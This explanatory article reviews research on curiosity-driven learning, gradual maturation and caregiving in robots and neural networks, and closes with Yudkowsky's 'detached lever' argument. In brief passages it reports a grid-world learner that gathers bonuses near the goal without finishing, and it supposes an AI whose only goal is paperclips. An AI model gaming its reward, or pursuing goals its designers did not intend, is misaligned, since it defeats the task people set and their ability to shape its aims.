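The numbers η and α set the weights of the second and third parts. Information gain measures how much an observation changes the robot's internal estimate of its situation. If p is the estimate before the observation and q the estimate after it, the gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Information gain is a better signal than raw error because an outcome the robot already expects to be random can differ from its prediction without changing its estimate much. The robot's world model is trained to reduce this same quantity, so a novelty stops producing information gain once the robot has understood it.

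Tinker and colleagues compared robots with no curiosity, robots curious about sight, touch and their own posture, and robots also curious about the feedback voice. After 60,000 rounds of training, the fully curious robots carried out 85.1% of the commands they had never trained on, against 41% for those without curiosity. With twice as much training, the robots without curiosity reached 80.8%, so curiosity roughly halved the training needed, but the robots could learn without it. The gain was largest on complex tasks such as pushing, according to OIST's *Success rate of robots with and without curiosity* (2026).

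Halfway through training, the curious robots often did not follow their instructions and knocked objects over, although no task required this. In OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, Theodore Tinker calls this behaviour play-like and says it sped up their learning.

In another experiment, the researchers swapped the meanings of two commands, so a robot told to "watch magenta pillar" was rewarded for going near the green pole, and vice versa. Nine of ten robots first got better at these exceptions, then got worse, and then recovered to a higher level than before. Children do something similar with irregular verbs when they say "went", then overapply the regular rule and say "goed", then return to "went". The robots' internal states suggest that they also overapplied a rule, since midway through training they grouped the two odd commands with the ordinary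 ones that used the same verb. Average success on the exceptions still ended at only 51%, and individual robots ranged from 5% to 90%.

Tinker and colleagues aimed to study how learning unfolds. They say they did not intend to show that their system outperforms other AI models, although the one conventional learning program they compared it with performed much worse. They also call the learning slow. At one step per second, a real robot would need up to three weeks of nonstop running to complete 60,000 trials of up to 30 steps and learn 17 words and phrases. The robots also had guidance, since a tutor's voice set every task and the program rewarded success.

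### Language models that suggest games

The Playground robot had to discover, with no prior knowledge, that it could bite a toy. A language model has been trained on text about drawers, cups and lids, so it can suggest what might be worth trying with them. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) use a language model to invent practice tasks for a robot before anyone assigns it real ones.

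The model proposes some tasks based on the scene, the robot's existing skills and a record of its failures. The program scores each task as novelty × learnability and picks the one with the highest score. Novelty is the average of 1/√(n + 1) over the combinations of object and skill in the task, where n is how often the robot has tried that combination. Learnability is 4r(1 − r), where r is the average success rate of the skills the task needs. It is 1 when r is one half, and 0 when the robot always succeeds or always fails. A task with a new combination therefore scores 1 if its skills have a 50% success rate, and 0.36 if they have a 90% success rate.

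Other copies of the model then write a short control program for the task, run it, check each step, diagnose failures and try again. When an attempt works, the system saves the useful pieces of code in a library for later.

This score is cruder than learning progress in that it measures how often the robot succeeds, not whether it is improving. A skill that works half the time by pure luck will always count as perfectly learnable, which is the same problem as with the wall. The novelty term reduces this problem because it falls to 0.1 after 99 attempts at the same combination.

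Zhang and colleagues let the system play for 50 rounds in a simulator and then tested it on new tasks. A basic program-writing agent succeeded 23.2% of the time without play, 24.7% after playing with randomly chosen tasks and 32.3% after curious play, so the choice of tasks mattered much more than practice alone. Their full system reached 43.8%, but it managed 36.3% with no play at all, so much of the gain came from checking and retrying. When a real robot arm had to pick up a cube or put it in a bowl, skills from simulated play raised its successes from 24 to 31 out of 80, a difference small enough to be chance. The robot also relied on ready-made control functions, which Zhang and colleagues say limits its dexterity.

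In September 2026 a Chinese company, Tashan Technology, opened a "robot kindergarten" for physical robots in Beijing with the team of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Chen Hang (陈杭, 2026) describes the project in *机器人在北京上“幼儿园”*. More than ten robots with electronic skin and reinforced bodies learn among soft objects such as ball-pit balls, and they generate their own rewards for exploring when their surroundings give no immediate feedback. The company calls the project exploratory. By the end of June, China had more than 70 conventional robot training grounds, where robots mainly copy human demonstrations, so curiosity-driven learning is still a minority approach.

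### What curiosity leaves out

The measured benefit of curiosity is speed, with learning about 2.6 times faster in the simulated room with the toy and about twice as fast in Okinawa. The benefit could be much greater in a richer world, where a robot has far more actions to choose from and is less likely to find a useful one by luck. The larger gain on pushing tasks suggests this, but nobody has shown that the gain continues up to anything like adult skill.

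Curiosity also can't make up for too few examples. When Tinker and colleagues cut the vocabulary from 180 possible commands to 48, the curious robots' success on untrained commands fell from 85% to below 30%. The robots still trained on a third of the commands, but 16 were too few for them to work out what each word contributed.

Designers still have to decide what counts as interesting, and the best answer may change as the learner improves. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared adults, children aged 8 to 12 and AI agents in a game resembling Minecraft. The variety of situations that players encountered rose quickly and then levelled off, while their control over the game's world kept growing. This suggests rewarding variety first and control later, which would be a form of maturation if the change followed a schedule.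 The evidence is correlational, though, and doesn't show that a robot trained this way would learn better. An earlier version of the paper (2025) also found preliminary signs that children explore better when they say their goals aloud.

None of these rewards distinguishes useful knowledge from useless knowledge. A household robot could make steady progress at predicting the pattern of clothes in a washing machine and never learn to cook. Oudeyer and colleagues don't believe learning progress could be a child's only motive, and expect it to work alongside other drives and outside rewards. People would have to supply most of those other goals for a robot.

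A robot guided by learning progress also can't distinguish a skill far beyond its current level from noise. If a robot that doesn't know the alphabet looks at a page of print, its errors stay high and it makes no progress, just as when it drives into the wall. It will turn to something else and return only through an occasional random action. A teacher who knows that the page is readable can start by teaching it the letters.

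## Does a learner do better if its body and senses mature gradually?

The main argument for gradual maturation is that a learner's early limits might help it in the same way that a teacher helps a beginner by starting with the letters. A learner that can handle only short sentences, large shapes or the movement of one joint has to start with those, so nobody needs to separate the easy material from the hard for it.

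### Starting small

The psychologist Elissa Newport called the idea "less is more" in work published around 1990. Children who start a new language usually end up speaking it better than adults who start at the same time, although adults are better at most other kinds of learning. Newport's explanation was that young children catch and remember only bits of what they hear. Suppose a word has three parts and the scene it describes has three features. An adult who takes in everything could match any of seven combinations of parts with any of seven combinations of features, giving 49 possible pairings. A child who catches one part and one feature has only one pairing to consider. That pairing will often be wrong, but the correct ones will recur.

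In *Learning and development in neural networks*, Elman (1993) tested the idea on a network that read sentences one word at a time and predicted the next word. Its only memory was a copy of its internal state from the previous step. The sentences came from a small artificial grammar with relative clauses, so the network sometimes had to connect words that were far apart. After "boys who the dog chases", for example, the next verb must be plural to agree with "boys", although "dog" is closer.

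The network failed when it trained on the full range of sentences from the start. Elman found two ways to make it succeed. One was a curriculum, which began with 10,000 simple sentences and replaced them with complex ones a quarter at a time. The other was maturation. The network saw the full range throughout, but Elman wiped its memory after every three or four words, then every four or five, and so on until he stopped. At first, the network could learn only from short sentences and fragments. From these it learned which words were nouns and verbs and how neighbouring words agree, and it could build on that when its memory lengthened.

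Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, could not confirm that the handicap was necessary. They trained similar networks on similar grammars, and the networks could learn the full language from the start, and often learned it better that way. The advantage of starting with the full language grew when the grammar restricted which nouns went with which verbs, as real languages do. If dogs bark and cats don't, the noun before a relative clause is a clue to the verb after it, so the network gains more by remembering the noun.

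In a longer article in 1999, Rohde and Plaut traced part of the disagreement to the random numbers that networks start with. Elman's were within about a thousandth of zero, so small that every word produced nearly the same internal state, which left training few differences to learn from. Networks that started with larger numbers did not get stuck. Rohde and Plaut also pointed out that this kind of network starts small without help. It can't connect a verb to a noun six words back until it has learned to hold information for one word, then two, so it learns short connections first regardless of how it is taught.

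One study gives Elman's idea some support. In *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*, Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025) limited how much preceding text small language models could effectively use, then relaxed the limit during training. These models did better on grammar tests than models with no limit or a permanent one. But the models with no limit also learned a good deal of grammar, so immaturity is not a requirement, contrary to what Elman's original result implied.

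### Stiff joints and growing bodies

The Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein observed that people learning a new movement stiffen some of their joints. A beginner on skates keeps the knees and ankles rigid at first, then loosens them with practice. Researchers call this freezing and freeing the joints. Freezing even a few joints leaves the learner with far fewer postures to try.

In 2002, Max Lungarella and Luc Berthouze tested gradual maturation on a small humanoid robot that hung from a frame and had to learn to swing itself. The robot struggled to settle into a good rhythm when it could move its hips and knees from the start. It did better when it learned with its hips first and the researchers freed its knees later. In 2004, they attached the robot to an elastic band, which made the effects of its movements harder to predict. Freeing the joints once, in order, was no longer enough.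 The robot had to freeze and free them again according to how well it was doing, rather than on a timetable of growth.

A learner may not need a programmer to freeze its joints. In *Emergent Proximo-Distal Maturation through Adaptive Exploration*, Stulp and Oudeyer (2012) gave a simulated arm a learning method that adjusts how much it varies each joint based on the results. At first the arm explored mainly with the joints nearest the shoulder, because those move the hand furthest, and it turned to the outer joints later. Infants gain control of their arms in roughly the same order. As with the robot dog's stages on its play mat, a sequence that looks like maturation can come from the learning itself.

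Changing the whole body has helped in simulation. In *Morphological change in machines accelerates the evolution of robust behavior* (2011), the roboticist Josh Bongard used simulated evolution to find controllers for robots that had to reach a light. Some robots always had four legs, while others started as legless, snake-like crawlers and grew legs. The populations with changing bodies evolved successful walkers sooner, and their walkers coped better with being knocked about. A crawler can't fall over, so the controllers could evolve to steer towards the light first and to balance later.

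Bongard shortened the crawling phase over the generations until the robots had legs from the start of their lives. Immaturity helped the search that produced the final robots, but those robots did not have to go through it.

The benefit probably depends on how hard the task is. Naya-Varela, Faíña and Duro (2020) compared simulated walkers with four, six and eight legs and found that growth helped more where walking was harder to learn. This fits Bongard's result, since a body that can't fall helps most when the learner would otherwise keep falling.

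MIMo, a simulated infant with touch, sight, balance and a sense of its own posture, gives researchers a better tool for studying growth. *MIMo grows! Simulating body and sensory development in a multimodal infant model* (López, Lenz and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that can be set to any age from birth to 24 months. Its limbs, weight, strength and eyesight change with age to match measurements of real infants. The team has not yet reported whether a MIMo that grows learns better than one that doesn't. They did test one kind of immaturity, slow signals between body and brain, and found it to be a disadvantage. MIMo learned to reach for a target with delays of 0, 50 and 200 milliseconds, but as the delay increased, it learned more slowly and its movements became shakier.

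### A blurred start

Newborns see little colour, and their vision is worse than 20/600, so they must be closer than 20 feet to see what an adult with normal sight can see from 600 feet. Pawan Sinha's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed that this poor early vision is good for them. The group runs Project Prakash, which finds and treats children in India who were born blind because of cataracts. Surgery gives these children much sharper sight than a newborn's, so they skip the blurred stage.

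After treatment, such children have lasting trouble with faces, especially with judging how the features are arranged. The usual explanation is that they missed a critical period for learning faces. Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018) offered another in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*. A newborn's sight is too blurred to show eyelashes or wrinkles, so it has to use large areas of the image to recognize a face. A child who starts with sharp sight can rely on small details and may never learn to combine them. A network trained on blurred faces and then on sharp ones developed detectors that covered larger areas than those of a network trained only on sharp faces. It also recognized faces better over a range of blur levels.

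Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, repeated the experiment and added a network that saw blurred and sharp faces mixed together throughout, a comparison the original lacked. This network did best. They then gave two networks 500 rounds of mixed training, but first gave one of them an extra 250 rounds of blurred faces. That network did worse. They concluded that the original result showed only that a network needs practice with blurred pictures if it will be tested on them.

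A further test comes from 36 Project Prakash patients who had surgery between the ages of 5 and 23 and differed in how well they could see beforehand. Those whose sight had been worse than a newborn's got better at recognizing objects but not faces, even after three years or more. Those who had at least a newborn's blurry sight improved at both. The blur hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the second group had also spent years looking at the world, so a critical period for faces would explain it too. The groups were small, and an overall statistical test did not confirm this difference between them.

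In *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues*, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues tested 10 patients, who recognized objects much less well in black and white than in colour. Children with normal sight did about equally well with both. The group then trained four networks on different sequences of pictures: grey throughout, colour throughout, colour then grey, and grey then colour (The Hindu, *Brains that don't see in greyscale first over-rely on colours*, 2024). The grey-then-colour network did best overall. According to MIT News' *Study explains why the brain can robustly recognize images, even without color*, it had learned to use brightness and kept doing so after colour was introduced. None of the four networks saw grey and colour pictures mixed together, so the objection to the blur experiment applies here too.

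The children's result also depends on how improvement is measured. The children with normal sight were already close to a perfect score, so they had little room to improve when colour was added. A rise from 95% to 97.5% is only 2.5 percentage points, but it halves the number of mistakes. Wallis and Martin (2025), in *No evidence that late-sighted individuals rely more on color for object recognition*, reanalysed the data on a scale that allows for this. On that scale, the data were between 3 and 33 times more probable if colour helped both groups equally than if it did not. Henrik Singmann, who refereed the analysis, reproduced it but thought the choice of scale was still an open question. Wallis and Martin also noted in one version of their paper that everyone saw the grey pictures first, so practice could account for some of the improvement with colour.

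### Networks with an infant's eyesight

Two studies from 2025 made the comparison that the earlier ones lacked. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, trained networks without labels on videos of objects. Over five stages, the pictures went from nearly grey to full colour, or from blurred to sharp. Other networks saw the same pictures in reverse or in random order. On a standard measure of errors on distorted images, where lower is better, the colour experiment came out like this:

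| Order of training pictures | Error score |
|---|---|
| Grey to colour | 84.8 |
| All stages mixed | 87.3 |
| Full colour throughout | 90.8 |
| Colour to grey | 94.1 |

Most of the gain over ordinary training came from including grey pictures, and their order added less. Order mattered more when Cai and colleagues combined colour and blur and trained on video from a child's head-mounted camera. In one type of network, infant-like stages followed by ordinary training gave 63.0% accuracy at naming objects in the child's surroundings, compared with 56.3% when the early stages were mixed up and 54.9% with ordinary training alone. On clear photographs from the internet, however, ordinary training did as well or better in two of the four types of network tested.

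Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, modelled development in more detail. They collected measurements of eyesight from birth to age 25 and made three things improve together: sharpness, colour and contrast sensitivity, which is the ability to see faint differences between light and dark. For colour, the program blended two versions of each picture:

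picture at age t = (1 − S) × grey version + S × colour version

S rises from 0 in a newborn to 1 in an adult. To simulate contrast sensitivity at a given age, the program split each picture into patterns of different widths and deleted those too faint for someone of that age to see.

The main test used pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the fraction of answers that name the shape, out of all answers that name either the shape or the texture. Adults score about 0.96, while a network trained on 1.5 million ordinary pictures scored 0.34. One version trained with the infant schedule scored 0.70 and also recognized ordinary pictures slightly better, at 65% against 63%. Another scored 0.90, but it came from a group of settings in which accuracy generally fell as shape bias rose. The schedule also made networks much harder to fool with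 deliberately altered images, raising accuracy from 11% to 39% in one such attack.

Lu and colleagues also shuffled the ages, so that the network saw the world as a newborn one moment and as a teenager the next. Its shape bias was weaker than with the natural order. Katzhendler and Weinshall found that order didn't help, perhaps partly because blur was the wrong thing to test. When Lu and colleagues let only sharpness mature, shape bias rose from 0.34 to 0.41, compared with 0.73 when only contrast matured. Their infant schedule was also less natural than it sounds, because they tried 48 combinations of settings before choosing the versions to study.

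Early experience can have lasting effects because the network doesn't rebuild its first detectors when it is given better pictures. In *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on blurred grey pictures for 100 rounds, then on normal ones for another 100. The network kept a set of detectors for large, colourless patterns. Its shape bias disappeared when the researchers removed fewer than a quarter of its first-layer detectors, starting with those least sensitive to colour.

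A vision model can develop a shape bias without starting with an infant's eyesight. In 2023, Google researchers reported a shape bias of 0.87 in a model with 22 billion parameters that trained on about four billion pictures. A schedule that gets a similar result from 1.5 million pictures would be very useful for a robot that has to collect its own, but a developer with enough pictures doesn't need one.

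### When learning closes

Maturation also changes how easily experience can alter a learner. The classic evidence comes from the 1960s and 1970s, when the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye in kittens. Closing the eye for a few days at four or five weeks of age left most cells in the visual cortex responding only to the other eye, and the damage was lasting. Closing an adult cat's eye for months had almost no such effect.

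The brain seems to end this period actively. In mice, the period doesn't begin until certain inhibitory nerve cells are working, and a drug that strengthens inhibition can bring it on early. In adult rats, researchers have partly reopened it by dissolving a mesh of molecules that forms around nerve cells. If the brain can still change but prevents itself from doing so, this presumably has a benefit, most obviously protecting what it has already learned.

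Artificial networks can have something like a critical period without such a brake. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2018), Achille, Rovere and Soatto trained a network to classify small photographs that were blurred at first, as if by a cataract, then trained it for a long time on clear ones. The network recovered if the blur was brief, but if it lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 rounds of training, the network remained permanently less accurate. In the worst cases, its error rate rose from about 6% to 18%. Showing it upside-down pictures early on did no comparable harm. The network formed certain detectors early, and later training on clear pictures could not fully undo this.

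Early blur harmed the networks of Achille and colleagues but helped those of Lu and colleagues. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) suggests that each account is incomplete, because prolonged deprivation may reduce accuracy while a short period followed by clearer sight may make a network more robust. The experiments also measured different things. Achille and colleagues tested their networks on clear photographs, where fine detail is useful, but the benefits of starting with an infant's eyesight appear mainly on distorted or misleading images.

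Language models, by contrast, don't seem to have a human-like critical period for a second language. For people, a second language gets harder to master the later they start, while a first language becomes harder to lose. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) trained models on one language and then another in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*. A late start did not hurt the second language, but the models largely forgot the first. They behaved more like people when the researchers added a penalty for changing parameters that the first language relied on:

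loss = error on the second language + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of a parameter, θᵢ* is its value at the end of training on the first language, and Fᵢ measures how much performance on the first language depends on that parameter. The strength of the penalty is set by λ. When λ is zero, the parameters can change freely. A large λ preserves the first language but makes the second harder to learn.

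*Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) extended the question to models that learn from sound. The models showed no clear critical period for telling speech sounds apart, and starting the second language later tended to improve their results. Models may not lose their first language completely, since *Lost but not erased* (2026) reports traces of a forgotten language in speech models. *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi, 2026) looked for similar effects inside text models, but its results are preliminary because it trained only one model per condition.

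If general learning from examples automatically produced critical periods, these models should have had them. Adults' difficulty with a new language therefore looks more like a product of the human brain and of adults' lives than a law of learning. Developers have no reason to reproduce it in a machine. They do need to protect old knowledge during new training, but they can mix in some old material, and they can save a complete copy of a robot's learned state beforehand.

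### Does the order of lessons matter?

A curriculum changes the material, not the learner, but the argument for it is the same. The largest test has come from BabyLM, a competition to train language models on no more text than a child might encounter. In the first round, in 2023, many teams tried some form of curriculum. The organisers concluded that these attempts were largely unsuccessful, though some brought modest improvements. A Cambridge team tried to imitate infants by ordering the text from easy to hard, changing the training task over time, and starting with a small vocabulary that grew. None of these methods consistently beat ordinary training. In the 2025 round, which also limited how much computation teams could use, the best results again tended to come from new network designs and training objectives.

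Rohde and Plaut's explanation probably applies here too. A language model learns common words and short patterns before rare words and long patterns, even from shuffled text, so sorting the text repeats what training already does. A hard sentence seen too early also does a model little harm, because it will see many more like it, whereas a robot that tries stairs too early may fall and be badly damaged.

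Order may matter more for video. Researchers at Indiana University sorted head-camera recordings by the infants' age and trained vision models on them in stages. The youngest infants mostly see faces, ceilings and other large, stable things, and their view changes slowly. The researchers suggest that this makes their recordings an unusually easy starting point for a system that learns by finding what stays the same from one moment to the next.

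A learner might also need to acquire its motives in a certain order. The human players of the Minecraft-like game suggested rewarding a machine for variety first. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba, 2026) used simulated evolution to search for such an order. A program had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Besides the reward for finishing, it could earn small bonuses for making something change, for reaching unfamiliar situations and for being close to the goal. These bonuses stand for the motives of a newborn, an older infant and an adolescent.

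When the bonuses followed that biological order, the program scored zero. With only the reward for finishing, it averaged 0.67, and the best evolved schedule raised this to 0.74. On a second task, the biological order scored zero again, compared with 0.87 for the finishing reward alone and 0.90 for the best evolved schedule. Every evolved schedule began with novelty, in line with the human players.

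The zeros may be due as much to the size of the bonuses as to their order, because programs given equal bonuses throughout also scored zero on both tasks. A program that earns something at every step near the goal has an incentive to stay there instead of finishing. The gains were also small compared with the variation between runs, and Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba did not test them for statistical significance. The experiment does show that copying a developmental sequence from biology can make a learner perform much worse.

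### Growing up inside an ordinary training run

Most AI systems already mature in one respect, because developers usually lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) as training goes on. The network changes quickly at first and more slowly later, like the annealing program that cools as it searches. Cai and colleagues lowered the learning rate for all their networks, including the "adult" ones that had no infant stage, so by a strict definition those networks matured a little too.

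Some language models also start with a shorter memory. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 (2024) mostly on passages of about 8,000 word fragments, then lengthened the passages in six steps to about 128,000. This resembles Elman's second method, but Meta did it to save money. The model compares each fragment with the others in the passage, so a passage 16 times as long needs about 256 times as many comparisons.

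Maturation therefore helps in some cases, but none of this evidence shows that it is necessary. It helps most when data are scarce, the body is hard to control, or the system will encounter distorted images. In most experiments where it helped, a learner without it also made progress, or another method worked about as well. Several features of human development, such as slow nerve signals and the increasing difficulty of learning new languages with age, look like by-products of biology that an engineer would leave out.

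Maturation also doesn't need to take long. Lu and colleagues simulated 25 years of visual development in 150 passes through their pictures, with each pass representing two months. The infant stages in Cai and colleagues' combined method took up the first 30% of a normal training run. A simulated body can grow quickly too, since MIMo can run faster than real time. With a physical robot, the only added delay would be the time someone needs to unlock a joint or fit longer legs.

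## Does a learning machine need caregivers and teachers?

A programmer can schedule a robot's growth, but care and teaching have to come from someone or something else. The case for nurture starts with what happens to children who go without it. A machine could need nurture for the same reasons a child does, or the need could be specific to human brains.

### Children without families

In 2001, when tens of thousands of Romanian children lived in institutions, researchers began a randomised trial in Bucharest. In the institutions, each caregiver typically looked after many children, who ate, slept and used the toilet on a fixed timetable. The researchers drew lots among 136 children, whose average age was 22 months. Half went to foster families the researchers had recruited and paid, and half stayed in the usual system. The draw mattered because families might otherwise have chosen the healthiest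 children.

Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022), in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, tested the children's IQ at 18. The foster group averaged 73.5 and the usual-care group 64.7. The benefit of family care is probably larger than this difference, because the comparison kept all the children in their original groups even though only 20 of the 68 in the usual-care group still lived in an institution by age four and a half. Romanians of the same age who had never lived in an institution averaged 94.8. They weren't randomly assigned to that group, so their higher average may partly reflect better nutrition or care before birth.

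The project aimed to improve children's relationships with caregivers, not their IQ. In a statistical analysis, the quality of early caregiving accounted for 49% of the gain in IQ. Attachment security, meaning how readily a child uses a caregiver as a refuge and a base for exploring, accounted for 71%. The two factors overlap, and neither was itself randomly assigned, so better food or schools may also have contributed.

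A child in an institution lacks conversation, help and protection as well as affection. A machine would clearly need some source of the information that conversation provides, but it is less clear what affection would do for it. If affection only makes a child explore more boldly, a programmer could get the same effect by setting a robot to take more risks.

### Children without a language

Some deaf children grow up with a family but without a language they can perceive. *Production of real signs but not pseudosigns affected by age of acquisition* (Nielson and Mayberry, 2025) states that more than 90% of deaf children are born to hearing parents, and many are first exposed to a sign language only years later.

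Miles, Hatrak and colleagues (2024), in *Argument ordering in simple sentences is affected by age of first language*, compared 11 deaf adults who first encountered American Sign Language (ASL) between the ages of 9 and 21 with 17 people who had signed from birth. The late learners had used ASL for about 20 years on average. Both groups described simple pictures, such as a girl eating a cookie. ASL normally puts the person acting first, then the action, then the object. When a picture showed a person doing something to a thing and signers mentioned all three, the lifelong signers always used that order, but the late learners used it in only 4 of 11 cases. One late learner signed the equivalent of "cookie eat girl" for one picture and "boy read book" for another. When a picture showed one person or animal acting on another, lifelong signers put the one acted on first in 21% of their descriptions.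 ASL allows this if the signer marks the change, for instance with a pause. Late learners sometimes used this order too, but without the marking.

The late learners did no worse than lifelong signers at estimating quantities, so the damage was not general. In an earlier study, *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills*, nearly all of the 30 adults, who had signed daily for at least 30 years, understood basic word order, whatever age they had started. Those who had started after 12 had trouble with finer points of grammar. Some of them may have already known another language. In *First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers*, Cormier, Schembri and colleagues (2012) found that people judged the grammar of British Sign Language less accurately the later they had learned it, but only up to about age eight. People who learned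 it after that seem to have had English to build on.

Nine of the 11 late learners in the ASL study had communicated with their families by gesture, but gesturing did not give them the grammar of a full language. Family life therefore can't replace exposure to language. A machine also needs that exposure, but it may not need it early, because the permanent harm to late learners comes from a critical period, which ordinary language models don't seem to have.

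### How a baby knows what a word refers to

When a parent in a cluttered kitchen says "whisk", the word could refer to dozens of things. Joint attention, in which two people attend to the same object or event, helps a baby narrow the choice. Some psychologists count any moment when both people are looking at the same thing, while others also require each to know that the other is attending. Sander, Çetinçelik and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Joint Attention*, applied both definitions to recordings of 39 one-year-olds playing with their caregivers. The second, more social definition better predicted how many words the children later knew.

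Babies get better at joint attention in their first year or so. In *Who Leads and Who Follows?*, Perapoch Amadó, Phillips and colleagues (2025) filmed 24 mothers playing with five-month-olds and 24 with 15-month-olds, and recorded 50 times a second where each person was looking. The older babies shared attention more often and for longer, and were better at both leading their mothers' attention and following it. They also looked at their mothers more, but this had little effect on whether the two attended to the same toy.

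The psychologist Chen Yu studies parents and children using eye trackers. He has found that when toddlers follow a parent's attention, they follow the parent's gaze less than 15% of the time. They usually watch the parent's hands, which are easier to see and often already on the object. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) describes a recent study of parents reading picture books to toddlers, in which the children's pointing did more than the parents' pointing to establish what a word meant. Children learned words more efficiently when they led and the parent followed.

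Much of what babies watch is everyday activity rather than a lesson. In another of Yu's studies, summarised in Pupil Labs' *How Children Learn from Everyday Life*, parents made peanut butter and jelly sandwiches in front of infants aged 12 to 25 months. The infants kept watching despite colourful toys nearby, especially when an action had a visible result, such as spreading the jelly. They paid even more attention when the parent also spoke and made eye contact. The study measured the infants' attention but not what they learned.

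### A robot that learned to follow a gaze

In 2003, the roboticist Yukie Nagai and colleagues in Osaka showed that a robot could learn joint attention without understanding what another person sees or wants. It sat opposite a caregiver, with several objects in view, and learned as follows:

1. The robot takes a picture of the caregiver's face.
2. It turns its cameras towards something eye-catching.
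3. If an object ends up in the centre of its view, the robot strengthens the link between that picture of the face and that movement, even if the caregiver was looking at something else.
4. As training goes on, it relies more on these links and less on whatever catches its eye.

Nobody told the robot when it had found the correct object. If it picks at random from five objects that move between trials, it will be wrong 80% of the time. But whenever the caregiver's face points 30 degrees to the left, the correct object is 30 degrees to the left, while the others could be anywhere. The robot learns the correct link between face direction and object position because that link recurs across trials, while the wrong ones vary.

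In 2006, Nagai, Minoru Asada and Koh Hosoda gave a similar robot a more active caregiver. The caregiver judged each attempt, accepting rough aim at first and demanding more accuracy as the robot improved. This technique, called scaffolding, made the robot learn faster. The robot's vision also started blurred and gradually sharpened, which made its final aim more accurate.

The robot learned to follow a gaze from side to side before up and down. *Infants learn to follow gaze in stages* reports a test of whether babies do the same. Six-month-olds followed neither kind of gaze, while 12-month-olds followed only the sideways kind. This fits the idea that babies learn the skill because following a gaze often leads to something interesting. But sideways movements of the head and eyes may be easier to see. If so, a baby who understood from birth what looking means would show the same pattern. Yu's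 results suggest that gaze may have been an unnecessarily hard cue for the robot to start with, and that a robot in a real home might do better to watch people's hands.

### Answering, showing and helping

Adults also teach by responding to what a baby has just done, which psychologists call contingent response. In a 2008 experiment, Michael Goldstein and Jennifer Schwade had some mothers respond as soon as their nine-month-olds babbled, while others responded at unrelated moments. Only the babies who got immediate responses started using the sound patterns they had just heard from their mothers. The feedback voice in the Okinawa experiment similarly named whatever the simulated robot had just done. In 2012, a team at the University of Hertfordshire had volunteers talk to a child-sized robot called DeeChee as if to a small child. DeeChee began by babbling random syllables, gradually produced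 more of the ones it heard most, and kept a word when the volunteer praised it. After a few minutes it could say some simple words, but it did not connect them to meanings.

Imitation is hard because a learner has to turn the sight of someone else's movement into a movement of its own body. A robot's arm may also have different joints from a person's. Engineers often avoid the problem by having a person steer the robot by remote control or move its arm by hand, so that the robot records the movement in terms of its own joints. A baby has no such direct link between its parents' movements and its own. *Fusing autonomy and sociality via embodied emergence and development of behaviour* (Kuniyoshi, 2019) suggests that being touched by others helps the baby find one. A fetus can learn to use its own movements to predict nearly every touch it feels. After birth, other people's touches don't fit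 these predictions, which may lead the brain to distinguish itself from others and to model their movements using the circuits that control its own. Kuniyoshi did not test this hypothesis on a robot.

Physical help can also speed up a robot's learning. In a 2015 study by Emre Ugur, Nagai and colleagues, a robot could reach towards an object and close its hand, but too clumsily to grasp the object alone. A person corrected the movement as it happened, much as a parent guides a child's spoon, so that the hand took hold of the object. The robot learned to grasp from these assisted successes.

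Each of these robots learned one thing from one kind of help. The experiments show that each form of teaching can work on a machine, but none gave a robot all of them for years. Kuniyoshi warns that separate models of imitation, joint attention and language may not fit together afterwards, and wants a single system to acquire these abilities one after another.

### The detached lever

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) that the idea of raising an AI like a child rests on a mistake. The essay describes a science-fiction captain who boards an alien ship that can pass through asteroids, pries off the lever that turns this power on, and takes it back to his own ship. In the story the lever still works, but in reality it would do nothing without the machinery it was attached to.

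On this view, loving and occasionally strict parents can shape a child because the child's brain evolved to respond to them. People overlook the brain's role because every child has such a brain, while parents differ. A lizard lacks one, so schooling would not educate it. Children also produce things that nobody taught them. For example, when they grow up hearing a jumble of languages without a consistent grammar, they create a new language that has one.

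Yudkowsky also argues from biology that an AI that becomes kind only if people treat it kindly would be harder to design than one that is kind regardless. In the same way, an animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always grows it, because it also has to detect the cold and connect that signal to its fur. Designers who can't build an AI that is kind regardless therefore can't rely on a good upbringing to make one kind. For example, a loving childhood wouldn't change the goal of an AI that wants only to make paperclips.

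One reply is that engineers can build the machinery. Yudkowsky accepts that this is physically possible but doubts that programmers would ever write out, line by line, all the responses that evolution gave to children. For some skills, they don't have to. Nagai's first robot started with only an attraction to eye-catching objects and a way to link faces with movements, and from these it learned to respond to a caregiver's gaze. Language models are a stronger case, because nobody wrote rules for how they should respond to a correction or a worked example. They learned this largely from text in which people correct and explain things to each other.

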